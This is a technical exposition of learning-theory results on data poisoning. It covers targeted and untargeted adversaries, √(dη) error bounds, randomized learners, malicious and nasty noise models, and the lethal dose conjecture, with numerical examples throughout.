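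At n = 10,000, poisoning raises the best error a learner can guarantee for all labellings of these points from about 0.000015 to at least 0.00056. The proved increase is of order dη, not √(dη). The clean bound at that sample size is 0.0054, nearly ten times 0.00056, and it comes from a different distribution, one with noisy labels.

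## What poisoning adds when the sample is large

At η = 0.001, an adversary can plant one false example among 1,000 patients or 1,000 among a million, and can shift the label frequencies by the same amount in both cases. Collecting more patients therefore stops helping once the excess error is near √(dη). The proof of the lower bound by Chornomaz and colleagues, like the proof of the clean bound, starts with a single coin.

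### One poisoned coin

A coin's bias is the probability p that it shows 1. An oblivious adversary with budget η sees the test label and then moves the bias by up to η. The learner receives n flips of the shifted coin. Let G(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after n flips of a coin with bias p.

If the test label is 1, the adversary lowers the bias to p − η. If it is 0, the adversary raises the bias to p + η. For p of at least ½, the learner's excess error is then

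½·(G(p+η) − G(p−η)) + (p − ½)·(2 − G(p+η) − G(p−η)).

The second term is never negative, and a mirror-image formula holds for p below ½. So the excess error is at least half the increase in G from p − η to p + η.

The argument assumes that the learner does well on clean data. If it doesn't, the bound already holds, because poisoned error is never below clean error. Take η = 0.01 and suppose that the clean excess error is at most √η/2 = 0.05 on every coin. At p = 0.6 a wrong guess adds 0.2 to the excess error, so the learner can predict 0 at most a quarter of the time, and G(0.6) is at least 0.75. For the same reason G(0.4) is at most 0.25, so G rises by at least 0.5 between the two coins. Ten windows of width 0.02 cover this range, so G rises by at least 0.05 across one of them, and the coin at the centre of that window has an excess error of at least 0.025.

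For general η, the band has width 2√η and contains about 1/√η windows. A shift of order η somewhere in the band moves the prediction by order √η, which forces an excess error of about √η/4.

This calculation does not depend on the sample size. Even an exact estimate of the shifted bias would not show which direction the adversary had moved it. On clean data, the biases that can mislead a learner lie within order 1/√n of ½, a range that shrinks as n grows. Under poisoning, the range stops shrinking at order √η.

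The learner can choose how steeply G rises. With a majority vote over a huge sample, G jumps from 0 to 1 at p = ½, and the adversary can make every prediction wrong when the coin is fair. If G rises very gradually, the adversary can do little, but the learner often predicts the less likely label even when the likelier one is obvious. Spreading the rise over a band of width about √η balances these two losses.

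### A random bias that is hard for every learner

The hard coin in this argument depends on the learner, but the proof for d coins needs a random bias that is hard on average for all learners at once.

Chornomaz and colleagues build it from a grid of evenly spaced values, 2η apart and centred on ½. With probability one half, the bias comes from this grid and the adversary attacks as before. Otherwise the bias is ½ − r or ½ + r, where r is an odd multiple of η, and the adversary does nothing. This choice of r makes the windows around the grid values exactly fill the band between the two end values.

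Let Δ be the rise of G across the whole band. On the grid, the rises of the separate windows add up to Δ, and the average excess error is at least ηΔ/(2r). At the ends it is r(1 − Δ). The overall average is therefore at least

½·(ηΔ/(2r) + r(1 − Δ)).

If r is at least √(η/2), this is smallest at Δ = 1, where it equals η/(4r). If r is also at most √η, this minimum is at least √η/4. For example, at η = 0.01, r is 0.09, the nine grid values run from 0.42 to 0.58, and every learner has an average excess error of at least 0.0278.

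The published proof allows any r between √η/2 and √η, but its last inequality fails at the lower end of that range. At r = √η/2, the expression reaches its minimum of zero at Δ = −1. Taking r as the largest odd multiple of η that doesn't exceed √η avoids the problem whenever η is at most 0.04. An adversary with a larger budget can leave part of it unused, so the lemma's bound of √η/16 still holds for every η below 1.

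A different random bias gives a larger constant and a shorter proof. Imagine N = 1/(2η) fair tosses, and let p be the share of ones among them. One of these tosses, picked at random, is 1 with probability p, so it can serve as the test label. If it is 1, the adversary lowers the bias by η, which is half a toss. If it is 0, the adversary raises the bias by half a toss. In both cases the shifted bias is

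(number of ones among the other N − 1 tosses + ½)/N.

This depends only on the other tosses, so it carries no information about the test label. Every learner errs with probability exactly ½, however many flips it sees. The best hypothesis errs with probability ½ − |p − ½|, so the average excess error equals the average distance of p from ½. For small η, this distance is close to √(η/π), or 0.56·√η. At η = 0.01, with 50 tosses, it is 0.056, twice the value from the grid.

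### From one coin to ten images

Now suppose each of d shattered points has its own coin. The adversary sees which point the test example has and shifts only that coin. Since the point carries a share 1/d of the distribution, moving its bias by dη changes the whole distribution by only η in total variation. In the running example, d = 10 and η = 0.001, so one false example in 1,000 overall is one in 100 among the patients who share the test image. The attack on that image is therefore the one-coin attack with a budget of dη = 0.01, and √η becomes √(dη).

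The remaining obstacle is that the adversary has to fix all d biases before the test image is drawn at random, and a learner may use the labels at the other images to infer the bias at this one. If all ten biases were equal, the learner could pool the whole sample. Replacing 0.1 percent of it would then move the pooled frequency by 0.001 instead of 0.01, and the excess error could fall to order √η.

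Independent random biases prevent this. Chornomaz and colleagues average the prediction at the test image over the biases of all the other images, which leaves a function of one bias, to which the one-coin bound applies. As in the clean proof, for each learner some fixed set of biases is at least as bad as the average, so the learner's excess error against the oblivious adversary is at least √(dη)/16. If the biases come from separate sets of fair tosses, the learner still errs exactly half the time and the bound is about 0.56·√(dη).

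### From shifting the source to editing the sample

The adversary in the original game edits a finished sample. In their study of targeted poisoning, Hanneke and colleagues describe how such edits can imitate a coin with a different bias. To raise the bias from p to p + q, the adversary leaves every 1 alone and changes each 0 to a 1 with probability q/(1−p). For a shift from 0.50 to 0.51, this probability is 0.02. The edited flips have exactly the same distribution as honest flips of a coin with bias p + q, and the expected number of edits in n flips is qn.

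The actual number can exceed the budget, so the large-sample proof of Chornomaz and colleagues shifts by only half the budget. The resulting bound is √(dη)/36, or 0.0028 for d = 10 and η = 0.001. With biases from fair tosses, the same halving gives 0.040 at n = 100,000, fourteen times as much, so 0.0028 is small mostly because of the grid argument and its rounding.

Blanc and Valiant handle the surplus differently. Their adversary aims for the full shift, then undoes edits until it is within budget. In a sample of m examples, it undoes at most 5√m edits on average. If m is at least 25n²/ε², where ε is the allowed discrepancy, a learner that looks only at a random subsample of n examples will probably see none of the undone edits. This approach keeps the full shift and covers many kinds of corruption, but it applies only to learners that subsample.

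For the coins, a simpler way to lose less of the bound is to shift the distribution by slightly less than η. With n = 1,000,000 and η = 0.001, the adversary may make 1,000 edits. If it shifts the distribution by 0.0009, it needs more than 1,000 edits with probability about 0.0004. Reducing the shift from 0.001 to 0.0009 lowers the bound by 5 percent, whereas halving the shift lowers it by 29 percent. The necessary safety margin shrinks as n grows, so the constant 0.56 also holds in the limit for an adversary who edits the sample.

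### One source for infinitely many sample sizes

In the proof without poisoning, the margin that makes learning hard shrinks as the sample size n grows, and on any fixed distribution a suitable learner eventually beats the lower bound. The biases in the poisoned construction lie within about √(dη) of ½ and do not depend on n.

With the halved shift, the grid construction gives each of the ten images 15 possible biases, so there are 15¹⁰, or about 580 billion, possible sources. For a given learner and every sufficiently large n, at least one of these sources has an excess error of √(dη)/36 or more. Since there are finitely many sources and infinitely many sample sizes, some source must have an excess error that large at infinitely many sample sizes. Chornomaz and colleagues call this result poisoned learning curves.

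Averaging over sample sizes as well as biases shows that a learner can't confine the damage to rare values of n, which "infinitely many" alone would allow, given the length of the list of sources. For every learner, there is a source in the list such that, for infinitely many M, the excess error averaged over all sample sizes up to M is at least √(dη)/36.

The source depends on the learner, and many sources are easy. If every image has a margin far above √(dη), a good learner loses little accuracy to this adversary.

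### Why deterministic learners fail

Poisoning can raise a deterministic learner's error far above √(dη). Hanneke and colleagues prove that an adversary can drive the learner's error on a single coin close to 1 with a budget that tends to zero as n grows.

A deterministic learner assigns a fixed prediction to each of the 2^n sequences of flips. Let G(p) be the probability that it predicts 1 when the coin shows 1 with probability p. If it predicts 1 after n zeros, it always errs on a coin that shows only zeros, and if it predicts 0 after n ones, it always errs on a coin that shows only ones. Otherwise G(0) = 0 and G(1) = 1. Since G is a polynomial in p, it is continuous, so G(q) = ½ for some bias q. At that bias, half of the probability lies on sequences with prediction 0 and half on sequences with prediction 1.

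Talagrand's 1995 inequality shows that two such halves must lie close together. Except with probability 1/n, √(n·ln(2n)) edits are enough to turn a random sequence into one that gives whichever prediction the adversary wants. The adversary knows the test label, so it can force the wrong prediction with probability at least 1 − 1/n. The best hypothesis errs at most half the time on any coin, so the excess error is at least ½ − 1/n.

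At n = 10,000 this takes about 315 edits, or 3.1 percent of the sample. At n = 1,000,000 it takes about 3,800, or 0.38 percent. Far fewer edits are enough for some rules. If the learner predicts according to whether the number of ones is odd, one edit always changes the prediction. An adversary that can make more edits can do more damage by starting from a coin with a smaller best error and first shifting it to q. Hanneke and colleagues use this to show that a deterministic learner's error can reach at least about twice the best error L*.

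Deterministic learners do well in the realizable setting. The learner of Hanneke and colleagues cuts the sample into about 7ηn blocks, trains a rule on each, and takes a majority vote. The adversary can alter examples in at most a sixth of the blocks. If fewer than a sixth of the rules were wrong about the test point beforehand, at most a third are wrong afterwards, and the vote is still correct. This gives an error of at most 42dη. The argument works only when the votes are lopsided, as they are with noise-free labels. When the labels are fair coin flips, the votes split almost evenly, and changing a few blocks can change the outcome.

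### A vote over a small random subsample

A randomized learner can make its probability of predicting 1 change gradually as the sample changes. For one coin, Chornomaz and colleagues do this by drawing a small random subsample and predicting its majority outcome.

With η = 0.01 again, the adversary can edit 100 of 10,000 flips of a fair coin. In a full majority vote, one label's lead over the other has a standard deviation of 100 before the edits. The edits change the lead by 200, so the vote is wrong about 98 percent of the time. If the learner instead votes over 25 flips drawn at random, the subsample contains at most 0.25 false flips on average. The prediction is noisier, and G rises gradually, from about 0.16 at p = 0.4 to 0.84 at p = 0.6.

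The normal approximation gives a worst excess error of about 0.066 for this small vote when n is large. No learner can guarantee less than 0.056, so discarding all but 25 of the 10,000 flips is close to optimal. The right number to keep is about 1/(4η). Chornomaz and colleagues suggest a subsample of order 1/η, and keeping exactly 1/η = 100 flips raises the worst excess error to 0.088.

Randomness helps much less when the adversary doesn't know the test example. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) studies adversaries who corrupt data that some hypothesis in the class fit perfectly before the corruption. If the adversary may replace a share η of the sample, the best error for deterministic hypotheses is 2η. Randomized hypotheses lower it to 3η/2, or to η if the learner knows how often each unlabelled point occurs. The deterministic bound comes from two hypotheses that disagree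 at one point of weight 2η. The adversary makes the labels there look like fair coin flips, and a deterministic learner must choose one of the two hypotheses. Randomizing removes at most half of the error in this model, whereas against targeted poisoning with noisy labels it reduces an excess error of about ½ to order √(dη).

### Weighting hypotheses by their training error

Subsampling alone gives a weaker bound for a general class. If a learner draws s examples at random and runs an ordinary agnostic learner on them, its excess error without poisoning is of order √(d/s), and a false example gets into the subsample with probability up to ηs. The best choice of s makes both quantities of order (dη)^(1/3), which is 0.22 at dη = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for √(dη). The bound still tends to zero if the adversary's share does, and Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) prove in *Learning and Certification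 under Instance-targeted Poisoning* that learning remains possible in that case.

The calculation assumes that a single false example can ruin the prediction. On one coin it can't, because changing a majority among s flips usually takes on the order of √s edits. A general learning rule may have no such resistance. Chornomaz and colleagues obtain it by using the whole sample and randomizing the choice of hypothesis. For a finite class of M hypotheses, their learner picks h with probability proportional to

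exp(−t × training error of h).

The number t sets how strongly the learner favours hypotheses with few mistakes. At t = 0 the learner ignores the data, and as t grows it approaches empirical risk minimization.

The cost in accuracy follows from a short calculation. Let W be the sum of the weights. The average of exp(t × training error) over the learner's choice is M/W, and W is at least the largest single weight. By Jensen's inequality, the average training error is then at most

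(smallest training error in the class) + ln(M)/t.

Stability, by contrast, improves as t gets smaller. Replacing a share η of the examples changes every training error by at most η, so each weight changes by a factor of at most exp(tη) in either direction, and each probability by a factor of at most exp(2tη). Chornomaz and colleagues deduce that the prediction at any point changes with probability at most 4tη. They set t = √(ln(M)/η), which makes the loss of accuracy √(η·ln M) and the loss from instability 4√(η·ln M). Another term, of order √(ln(M)/n), accounts for the difference between training error and true error.

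The factor 4 is larger than necessary. If the odds of predicting 1 change by a factor of at most exp(2tη), the probability changes by at most tη/2. With a slightly larger t, the two losses add up to √(2η·ln M), compared with 5√(η·ln M) in the published analysis. For all 1,024 labellings of the ten images at η = 0.001, the total is 0.12 instead of 0.42.

### Infinite classes

An infinite class H has no finite M, so the learner first replaces H with a finite cover, which is a set of hypotheses such that every member of H agrees almost everywhere with one of them. The full procedure has three steps.

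1. Split the sample into halves, and draw a random subsample T of about √(d/(4η)) examples from the first half.
2. For each labelling that H can produce on T, keep one hypothesis.
3. Compute training errors on the second half, and pick one of the remaining hypotheses by exponential weighting.

If T has s points, at most (es/d)^d hypotheses remain. Taking M = (es/d)^d turns √(η·ln M) into √(dη)·√(ln(es/d)).

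A larger T makes the cover finer but is more likely to contain a false example, which lets the adversary influence which hypotheses remain. For a cover with error ε, order d/ε examples are enough, up to a logarithm, because whether two hypotheses agree at a point involves no label noise and the faster realizable rate applies. At ε = √(dη), T then has order √(d/η) examples and contains a false one with probability of order √(dη). For d = 10 and η = 0.001, T contains 50 examples, and the chance of a false one among them is at most 10 percent. A standard argument would need order d/ε² examples, which is 1/η at the same ε, and the adversary could then expect to place a false example in T.

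For η below 1/(4d) and n of at least 1/η, Chornomaz and colleagues arrive at a poisoned excess error of at most

36·√(dη)·log(e/(dη)).

This upper bound matches the lower bound up to the constant and the logarithm, but it is far too large to use as a numerical guarantee. Guessing at random gives an excess error of at most ½ under any attack, and the upper bound exceeds ½ unless dη is below roughly 10⁻⁶. With d = 10, this means fewer than about one false example in ten million. At dη = 10⁻⁶, the upper bound is still about 19,000 times the lower bound √(dη)/36.

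Most of the looseness comes from the analysis. On ten equally frequent images, exponential weighting over all 1,024 labellings is equivalent to making a separate randomized prediction for each image, so its excess error can be calculated directly. The figures below are for d = 10, η = 0.001 and a very large sample.

| Bound | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Lower bound of Chornomaz and colleagues, √(dη)/36 | 0.0028 |
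| Lower bound from fair tosses | 0.056 |
| Exponential weighting at t = 83, calculated directly | 0.066 |
| Guarantee for 1,024 hypotheses | 0.42 |
| Guarantee for any class of VC dimension 10 | 20 |

The formula √(ln(M)/η) gives t = 83. So the published learner for finite classes is nearly optimal on this family, though its guarantee is more than six times too high. No comparable calculation exists for richer classes of VC dimension 10, and the true constant could be larger there.

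The √(dη) rate can also be derived from an earlier theorem. Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, combine the same ingredients (a random subsample, a cover and exponential weighting) to make predictions insensitive to any single example. Exponential weighting is a standard tool of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a result. If replacing one example may change the probability of a prediction by at most γ, their learner reaches excess error α with on the order of d/(γα) + d/α² examples, up to logarithmic factors. An adversary who replaces ηn examples can then change the probability by at most γηn. Setting γ = α/(ηn) limits this change to α, and the first term becomes dηn/α², which is at most n when α is at least about √(dη). Dagan and Feldman mention only that stability gives some protection against targeted poisoning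 and don't work out this rate.

### When the adversary sees the random bits

The analysis so far assumes private randomness, where the adversary cannot see the learner's coin tosses. The vote over 25 flips fails under public randomness, a stricter setting, because an adversary who knows which 25 flips the learner will use can decide the vote with at most 13 edits.

Chornomaz and colleagues fix this by changing how the learner uses its randomness. For a sample S and a point x, let A(S, x) be the probability that the original learner predicts 1. The new learner draws a single number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 at x exactly when U is at most A(S, x). Each prediction has the same probability as before.

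If the test label is 1, the adversary has to bring A(S′, x) below U to cause a mistake. Its best edit is the one that makes A(S′, x) as small as possible, and that edit is the same for every U. An adversary that sees U can therefore tell whether the attack will succeed, but it can't find a better one. So the new learner's poisoned error under public randomness is no higher than the original learner's error under private randomness.

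Once U is known, the learner is deterministic, and deterministic learners fail on some coin. But the adversary must choose the coin before U is drawn. In the example with 25 flips and η = 0.01, if the learner computes the probability from the whole of a very large sample, a fair coin gives A values near 0.5, and the adversary can move them between about 0.46 and 0.54. If U falls in that range, as it does for 8 percent of its values, the adversary can force either prediction and always wins. For other values of U, the learner fails on other coins in the band, but no single coin makes it fail for most values of U.

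Exponential weighting always outputs a member of H, but the converted learner may not, because it compares U with a separate probability at each point.

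## Comparing the cost of poisoning with the clean bound

Against a targeted adversary, the worst-case excess error stops falling near √(dη), while on honest data it keeps falling as √(d/n). The ratio of the two rates is

√(dη) / √(d/n) = √(ηn) = √k,

where k = ηn is the number of examples the adversary may replace. The VC dimension cancels, so the ratio is the same for simple and complex classes. It is 1 when the adversary can replace a single example and 10 when it can replace 100. For d = 10 and η = 0.001, both rates are 0.1 at n = 1,000. At n = 100,000 the clean rate is 0.01 and the poisoned rate is still 0.1.

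One false example in 1,000 can cause as much error as chance does, because a targeted adversary can use it where a vote is close. When the adversary replaces k examples, the error of majority votes increases on the order of k·√(d/n), until they are nearly always wrong. The randomized learner of Chornomaz and colleagues reduces the factor k to √k, up to a logarithmic factor.

### When the adversary doesn't know the test example

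An untargeted adversary has to damage a single hypothesis, whose error counts over all test examples.

Replacing a share η of the sample changes the training error of every hypothesis by at most η. Let g be the hypothesis that empirical risk minimization picks from the poisoned sample, and let h be the best hypothesis in H. On the poisoned sample, g makes no more mistakes than h. On the honest sample, the training error of g can be at most η higher than on the poisoned one, and that of h at most η lower, so g is at most 2η worse than h. If training and true error differ by at most Δ on the honest sample, then

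L(g) ≤ L* + 2Δ + 2η.

The guarantee on clean data was L* + 2Δ, so the adversary adds at most 2η to it, whatever the VC dimension. Putting all the false examples on one of the ten images shifts the label frequencies there ten times as far as spreading them evenly would, but that image accounts for only a tenth of the test examples.

No learner can avoid a loss of order η. Take a single image and two coins with margin 2η, one favouring each label. By changing a share η of the labels on average, the adversary can make either coin look fair. The learner then picks the less likely label with probability at least ½ under one of the two coins, and this mistake costs 2η, so its excess error is at least η. (The number of changes varies and can exceed the budget, but a slightly smaller margin solves this when η is above √(d/n), which is the only case where the bound is needed.)

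A majority vote can lose nearly the full 2η, because when a coin's probability of heads is slightly less than η away from one half, the adversary can push the observed frequency to the other side of one half. With a large sample from one coin, a learner can limit the loss to η by randomizing its prediction when the observed frequency is within η of one half.

The adversary may also leave the sample alone, so the clean bound still applies, and the optimal excess error is of order

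√(d/n) + η.

The two terms are equal when the adversary can replace √(dn) examples. For d = 10, this is 100 examples at n = 1,000, or 10 percent of the sample, and 1,000 at n = 100,000, or 1 percent. √(dn) is also roughly the total effect of chance on the labels. At n = 1,000, chance moves the lead at each image by about 10 votes, and an untargeted adversary has to match that at all ten images.

A targeted adversary does more damage for two reasons. It can use its whole budget on the test image, which turns η into dη, and it knows the test label, which turns dη into √(dη). The benefit of knowing the label is clearest when the coin is exactly fair. Both predictions are then equally good, so an untargeted adversary can do no harm, but a targeted one can still make a majority vote over a large sample wrong almost every time.

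When η = 0.001 and d = 10, more data stops helping against a targeted adversary at about n = 1/η, or 1,000 examples, and against an untargeted adversary at about n = d/η², or 10 million examples.

### Malicious noise, nasty noise and contamination

Research on untargeted poisoning began with a model that Valiant proposed in 1985 and Kearns and Li (1993) developed further in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. Each time the learner requests an example, it receives an honest one with probability 1−η. Otherwise, an adversary with unlimited computing power and knowledge of the target and the learner's internal state chooses the example. Some hypothesis in the class fits the honest data perfectly.

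The limit on a learner's accuracy again comes from two hypotheses that disagree at a single point. If the point has weight w, clean examples of it arrive at rate (1−η)w, and the adversary can match them with opposite labels if (1−η)w = η. A learner that must choose one label then has error w = η/(1−η) on one of the two targets. *Sample Efficient Strategies for Learning in the Presence of Noise* (Cesa-Bianchi et al., 1999) states the equivalent result that no sample is large enough to guarantee error ε when the noise rate is ε/(1+ε) or more. For ε = 0.1, that noise rate is about 9.1 percent.

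They also prove that if the noise rate is lower than this limit by Δ, the learner needs on the order of

ε/Δ² + d/Δ

examples, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1, d = 10 and Δ = 0.01, each term is 1,000. At Δ = 0.001 the term ε/Δ² is 100,000 and d/Δ is only 10,000. Near the limit, the sample size therefore hardly depends on the VC dimension, because the difficulty lies in one point with almost balanced labels, as in the single-coin problem.

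Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999) introduced nasty noise in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*. The adversary inspects the complete honest sample and then replaces a share η of it. This is the untargeted game described above, except that some hypothesis fits the honest data perfectly. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) observes that learning under nasty noise is at least as hard as under malicious noise at the same rate. A nasty adversary also chooses which honest examples to remove.

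Blanc determined how much the error grows when the adversary can choose which honest examples to remove. With randomized hypotheses, the optimal error is ½·η/(1−η) under malicious noise and 3η/2 under nasty noise, so the choice adds about η. Blanc cites a general method that turns a learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error τ(1−η) + η under nasty noise, and setting τ = ½·η/(1−η) gives exactly 3η/2. The best error for deterministic hypotheses is 2η in general, but they can do about as well as randomized ones if no single point has high probability.

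These constants lie between ½ and 2, and none depends on d, which agrees with the term η derived from the two coins. The clean term is smaller here because the honest labels have no noise. Under nasty noise, the target makes at most ηn mistakes on the poisoned sample. A hypothesis whose true error is well above both 2η and d/n (up to a logarithm) makes more than 2ηn mistakes on the honest sample. The adversary can remove at most ηn of them, so more than ηn remain and empirical risk minimization doesn't choose that hypothesis. The error is therefore of order d/n + η up to logarithms, and the two terms are equal when the adversary can replace d examples.

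Robust statistics has a similar formula for estimation. In Huber's contamination model, each observation comes from an arbitrary distribution with probability η and otherwise from the distribution of interest. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2015) proves a lower bound that combines the error on clean data with the modulus of continuity, which is the largest distance between two parameter values that contamination can make indistinguishable. The two coins that both look fair are a small example.

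The squared error in estimating the centre of a distribution in p dimensions is at least of order p/n or η², whichever is larger. The distance error is therefore at least of order √(p/n) or η, the same two terms as for untargeted agnostic learning, with p in place of d. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) gives the general form of the optimal rate as the maximum of the clean rate and the modulus.

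The crossover depends on what the statistician wants to estimate. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) shows that for some measures of loss, the optimal rate depends on η in other ways. *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (2017) studies how to estimate a probability density at one chosen point. For a density with smoothness index 1, contamination does not affect the rate while η is below n^(−2/3). At n = 1,000,000 this is about 100 false observations, compared with 1,000 for a one-dimensional mean. Only observations near the chosen point help the estimate, so false observations placed there do more damage, much as they do when a targeted adversary puts them all on the test image.

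### The crossover in each model

The optimal error under targeted poisoning in the realizable setting is of order dη, by the bounds of Hanneke and colleagues. The clean rate is d/n, so poisoning increases the rate by a factor of ηn = k, compared with √k in the agnostic setting. An adversary who can replace 100 examples therefore multiplies the clean rate by 100 in the realizable setting and by 10 in the agnostic one. The poisoned rate is still larger in the agnostic setting, at 0.1 compared with 0.01 when d = 10 and η = 0.001.

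The table below leaves out constants and logarithms. The crossover is the number of replaceable examples at which the poisoning term equals the clean rate.

| Model | Clean rate | Poisoning term | Crossover | Crossover at d = 10, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, agnostic | √(d/n) | √(dη) | 1 | 1 |
| Targeted, realizable | d/n | dη | 1 | 1 |
| Untargeted, agnostic | √(d/n) | η | √(dn) | 100 |
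| Untargeted, realizable | d/n | η | d | 10 |
| Huber contamination, centre in d dimensions | √(d/n) | η | √(dn) | 100 |

### Poisoned data worth 1/η clean examples

In both targeted models, replacing n with 1/η in the clean rate gives the poisoning term. A learner facing budget η can therefore guarantee about the same error as one with 1/η clean examples. If a targeted adversary can falsify one example in a thousand, a learner with a million examples can guarantee only about the same error as one with a thousand clean examples.

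In the realizable setting, Hanneke and colleagues prove half of this pattern in a strong form. Their partition-and-vote method turns any learner into one whose poisoned error is at most six times the original learner's clean error on 1/(7η) examples. This bound holds for each realizable distribution, not only the worst one. For example, suppose there are ten equally frequent images with noise-free labels, and the learner memorizes labels and guesses on unseen images. At η = 0.001, each block of the partition has 143 examples and misses a given image with probability 0.9^143. The poisoned error is then below one in a million, while the worst-case guarantee 42dη, with d = 10, is 0.42.

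The resulting vote usually lies outside H. Hanneke and colleagues also give a proper learner for halfspaces, but it needs blocks smaller by a factor of order d, and the factor of six becomes 4d. Its error is of order d³η, and they leave open whether a proper learner can do better.

No such conversion exists in the agnostic case, because a factor of six would also multiply L*. The pattern there follows only from comparing the two final rates.

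A random subsample of 1/η examples contains one false example on average. A popular explanation of the pattern is that a learner therefore can't trust a larger subsample. This doesn't prove a lower bound, because a learner may use the whole sample. It also doesn't account for targeting, since an untargeted adversary can plant just as many false examples but only forces a loss of order η.

It also does not prove the upper bound, because a subsample of 1/η examples contains at least one false example about 63 percent of the time. A smaller subsample makes this less likely but gives the learner less data. With s examples in the realizable setting, the error is at most about d/s + ηs. The best choice is s = √(d/η), which gives 2√(dη) instead of the optimal order dη. When dη = 0.01, 2√(dη) is 0.2.

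Subsampling is enough if the adversary's share of the sample, k/n, tends to zero. In *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, Gao and colleagues train on √(n/k) randomly chosen examples. The probability that any of them is poisoned is at most √(k/n), which goes to zero as the subsample grows.

However, the method needs far more examples than necessary. Suppose the adversary can replace √n examples, and the learner wants an error of 0.1 with d = 10, which takes about 100 clean examples in the realizable setting. The subsample reaches 100 examples only at n = 100 million, while about 10,000 examples are enough at the optimal rate, dk/n = d/√n.

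### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a similar rule for single predictions. Suppose the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to reliably predict the most likely label at a given test point. They conjecture that no defence trained on N examples can withstand more than order N/n insertions and removals. The conjecture covers only learners that respond sensibly to the data, since a learner that always gave the correct answer would need neither examples nor a defence.

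Wang and colleagues prove the rule for a task they call instance memorization, in which m equally frequent inputs have unrelated, noise-free labels. A learner needs on the order of m examples before it is likely to have seen the test input. The adversary can relabel every copy of that input, which takes about N/m changes. They also prove the rule for a task in which the learner must match k known clusters with k labels. The clean sample size for that task is on the order of k, and the attack changes on the order of N/k examples.

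Their general argument compares two distributions that require different predictions at the test point. If their total variation distance is δ, a learner needs at least order 1/δ examples to tell them apart, and an adversary can make a sample of size N from one look like a sample from the other with δN changes on average. With noisy labels, the learner can need far more than 1/δ examples. For example, two coins with margin ρ in opposite directions are at distance ρ, but telling them apart takes order 1/ρ² flips.

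The rule fails for a single noisy coin. At a margin of 0.0075, majority vote needs about 10,000 clean flips to be right 77 percent of the time. By the rule, about 100 false flips in a million should then be enough to defeat the vote. But in a million flips the more likely label leads by about 7,500, with a standard deviation of 1,000, so the adversary has to relabel about 3,750 flips to cancel the lead. At a margin of 0.075, the rule gives 10,000, while canceling the lead takes about 37,500. The discrepancy grows from a factor of about 4 to about 40 as the margin shrinks, so no fixed constant can fix the rule. The proof by Wang and colleagues for normally distributed classes has the same weakness, since it bounds the clean sample size only from below.

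The worst-case rate √(dη) doesn't change, because it is for a learner that must handle every coin, including the fair one on which majority vote fails.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) still treats the rule as a conjecture with proofs for special cases. It also argues that the conjecture overestimates untargeted attacks, because different test examples may require different false training data, and one poisoned training set may not work for all of them. The gap between √(dη) and η is consistent with this.

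The conjecture also has consequences for defences. Deep Partition Aggregation is a partition-and-vote method for practical models such as neural networks. To change a prediction, the adversary must alter at least about half as many parts as the winning label's lead in votes. If each model needs n examples, there are N/n parts, so the defence can withstand on the order of N/n changes.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models with stronger data augmentation, which uses altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the models then needed half as much data to reach similar accuracy, and the defence provably withstood roughly twice as many changes. On the traffic-sign set GTSRB, the models needed a quarter to a third as much data, and the defence withstood more than three times as many changes. The experiments support the claim that data-efficient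 learners make better defences, but they can't show that no other defence does better.

### Worst-case rates and actual harm

Including constants can shift the crossovers in the table considerably. With 0.17 in front of the clean rate, an untargeted adversary at n = 1,000 reaches the crossover at about 17 examples instead of 100. For targeted agnostic learning, the published constant 1/36 moves the crossover from one replaceable example to about 37. With the better constant 0.56, which applies when k is large, the poisoned bound is about 3.3·√k times the clean one. In the targeted realizable case, the proved constants range from 1/32 to 42, so at d = 10 and η = 0.001 the optimal error could be between 0.0003 and 0.42.

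The ratio √k also compares errors on different data sources. At n = 100,000 and d = 10, clean learning is hardest when the margin is 0.0075. The sources that are hard under a targeted attack with η = 0.001 have typical margins of about 0.1, where a learner with 100,000 clean examples has almost no excess error. The harm an adversary does on one source can be much smaller or much larger than the difference between the two worst cases.

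Suppose a learner takes a separate majority vote for each image, with d = 10, n = 100,000 and η = 0.001. Each image has about 10,000 examples, and the adversary may relabel 100 of them. If all ten images have a margin of 0.2, the likelier label leads by about 2,000 votes. The attack reduces that lead by 200, or about two standard deviations, and does almost no harm. If the labels are fair coin flips, the same attack raises the excess error from 0 to about 0.48. The best lower bounds for the worst cases with and without poisoning are 0.056 and 0.0017, which differ by only about 0.054.

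The cost of poisoning also depends on the distribution of the inputs. For halfspaces through the origin in d dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Gao and colleagues prove that learning remains possible exactly when the adversary's share is small compared with 1/√d. Under the worst-case rate dη, the share would have to be small compared with 1/d. For d = 100, the critical share is of order 10 percent on the sphere and 1 percent in the worst case. A small share η of false examples can tilt the separating plane by an angle of order η, and only about a share η·√d of the points lie within that angle of the plane.

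A model's accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to how much poisoning will harm it. Gao and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour rules, logistic regression and two kinds of neural network on real data, and found that models with high clean accuracy, convolutional networks in particular, could be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. Dropout and L2 regularization, two standard ways of limiting overfitting, did not make the models more robust.
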